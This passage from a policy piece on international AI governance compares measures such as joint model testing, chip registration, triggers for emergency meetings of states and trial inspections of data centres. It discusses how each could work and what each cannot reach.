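| Sharing incident reports | Governments that already require them | Incidents in countries with no such duty |
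| Testing models jointly | National AI institutes | A right of access if a company refuses |
| Assessing the science | The UN panel | Power to demand unpublished data |
| Registering new chips | Manufacturers and their governments | Chips already sold, and those from countries outside the scheme |
| Calling states together | Governments that agree on a trigger | A duty to attend |
| Trial inspections | A government and a willing company | Evidence about anyone unwilling |

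Calling states together would take few resources, but governments would have to agree beforehand on what triggers a meeting. They could agree, for example, that officials would meet within a week if two national institutes found the same dangerous ability in a model. Requiring two institutes would reduce false alarms, and neither government could block the meeting simply by disputing the other's test. The institutes would need early access to the model, which at present depends largely on the developer's consent.

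Trial inspections would probably teach the designers of an AI agreement the most. Those held for the Chemical Weapons Convention helped show companies that inspectors could work without taking away trade secrets. A country with a large data centre could invite a mixed team to spend a month there. The operator would hide an undeclared training run among its ordinary work, and the inspectors would try to account for enough of the chips' time to detect it. Another team would then examine the inspectors' notes to see what the inspectors had learned about the data centre's customers.
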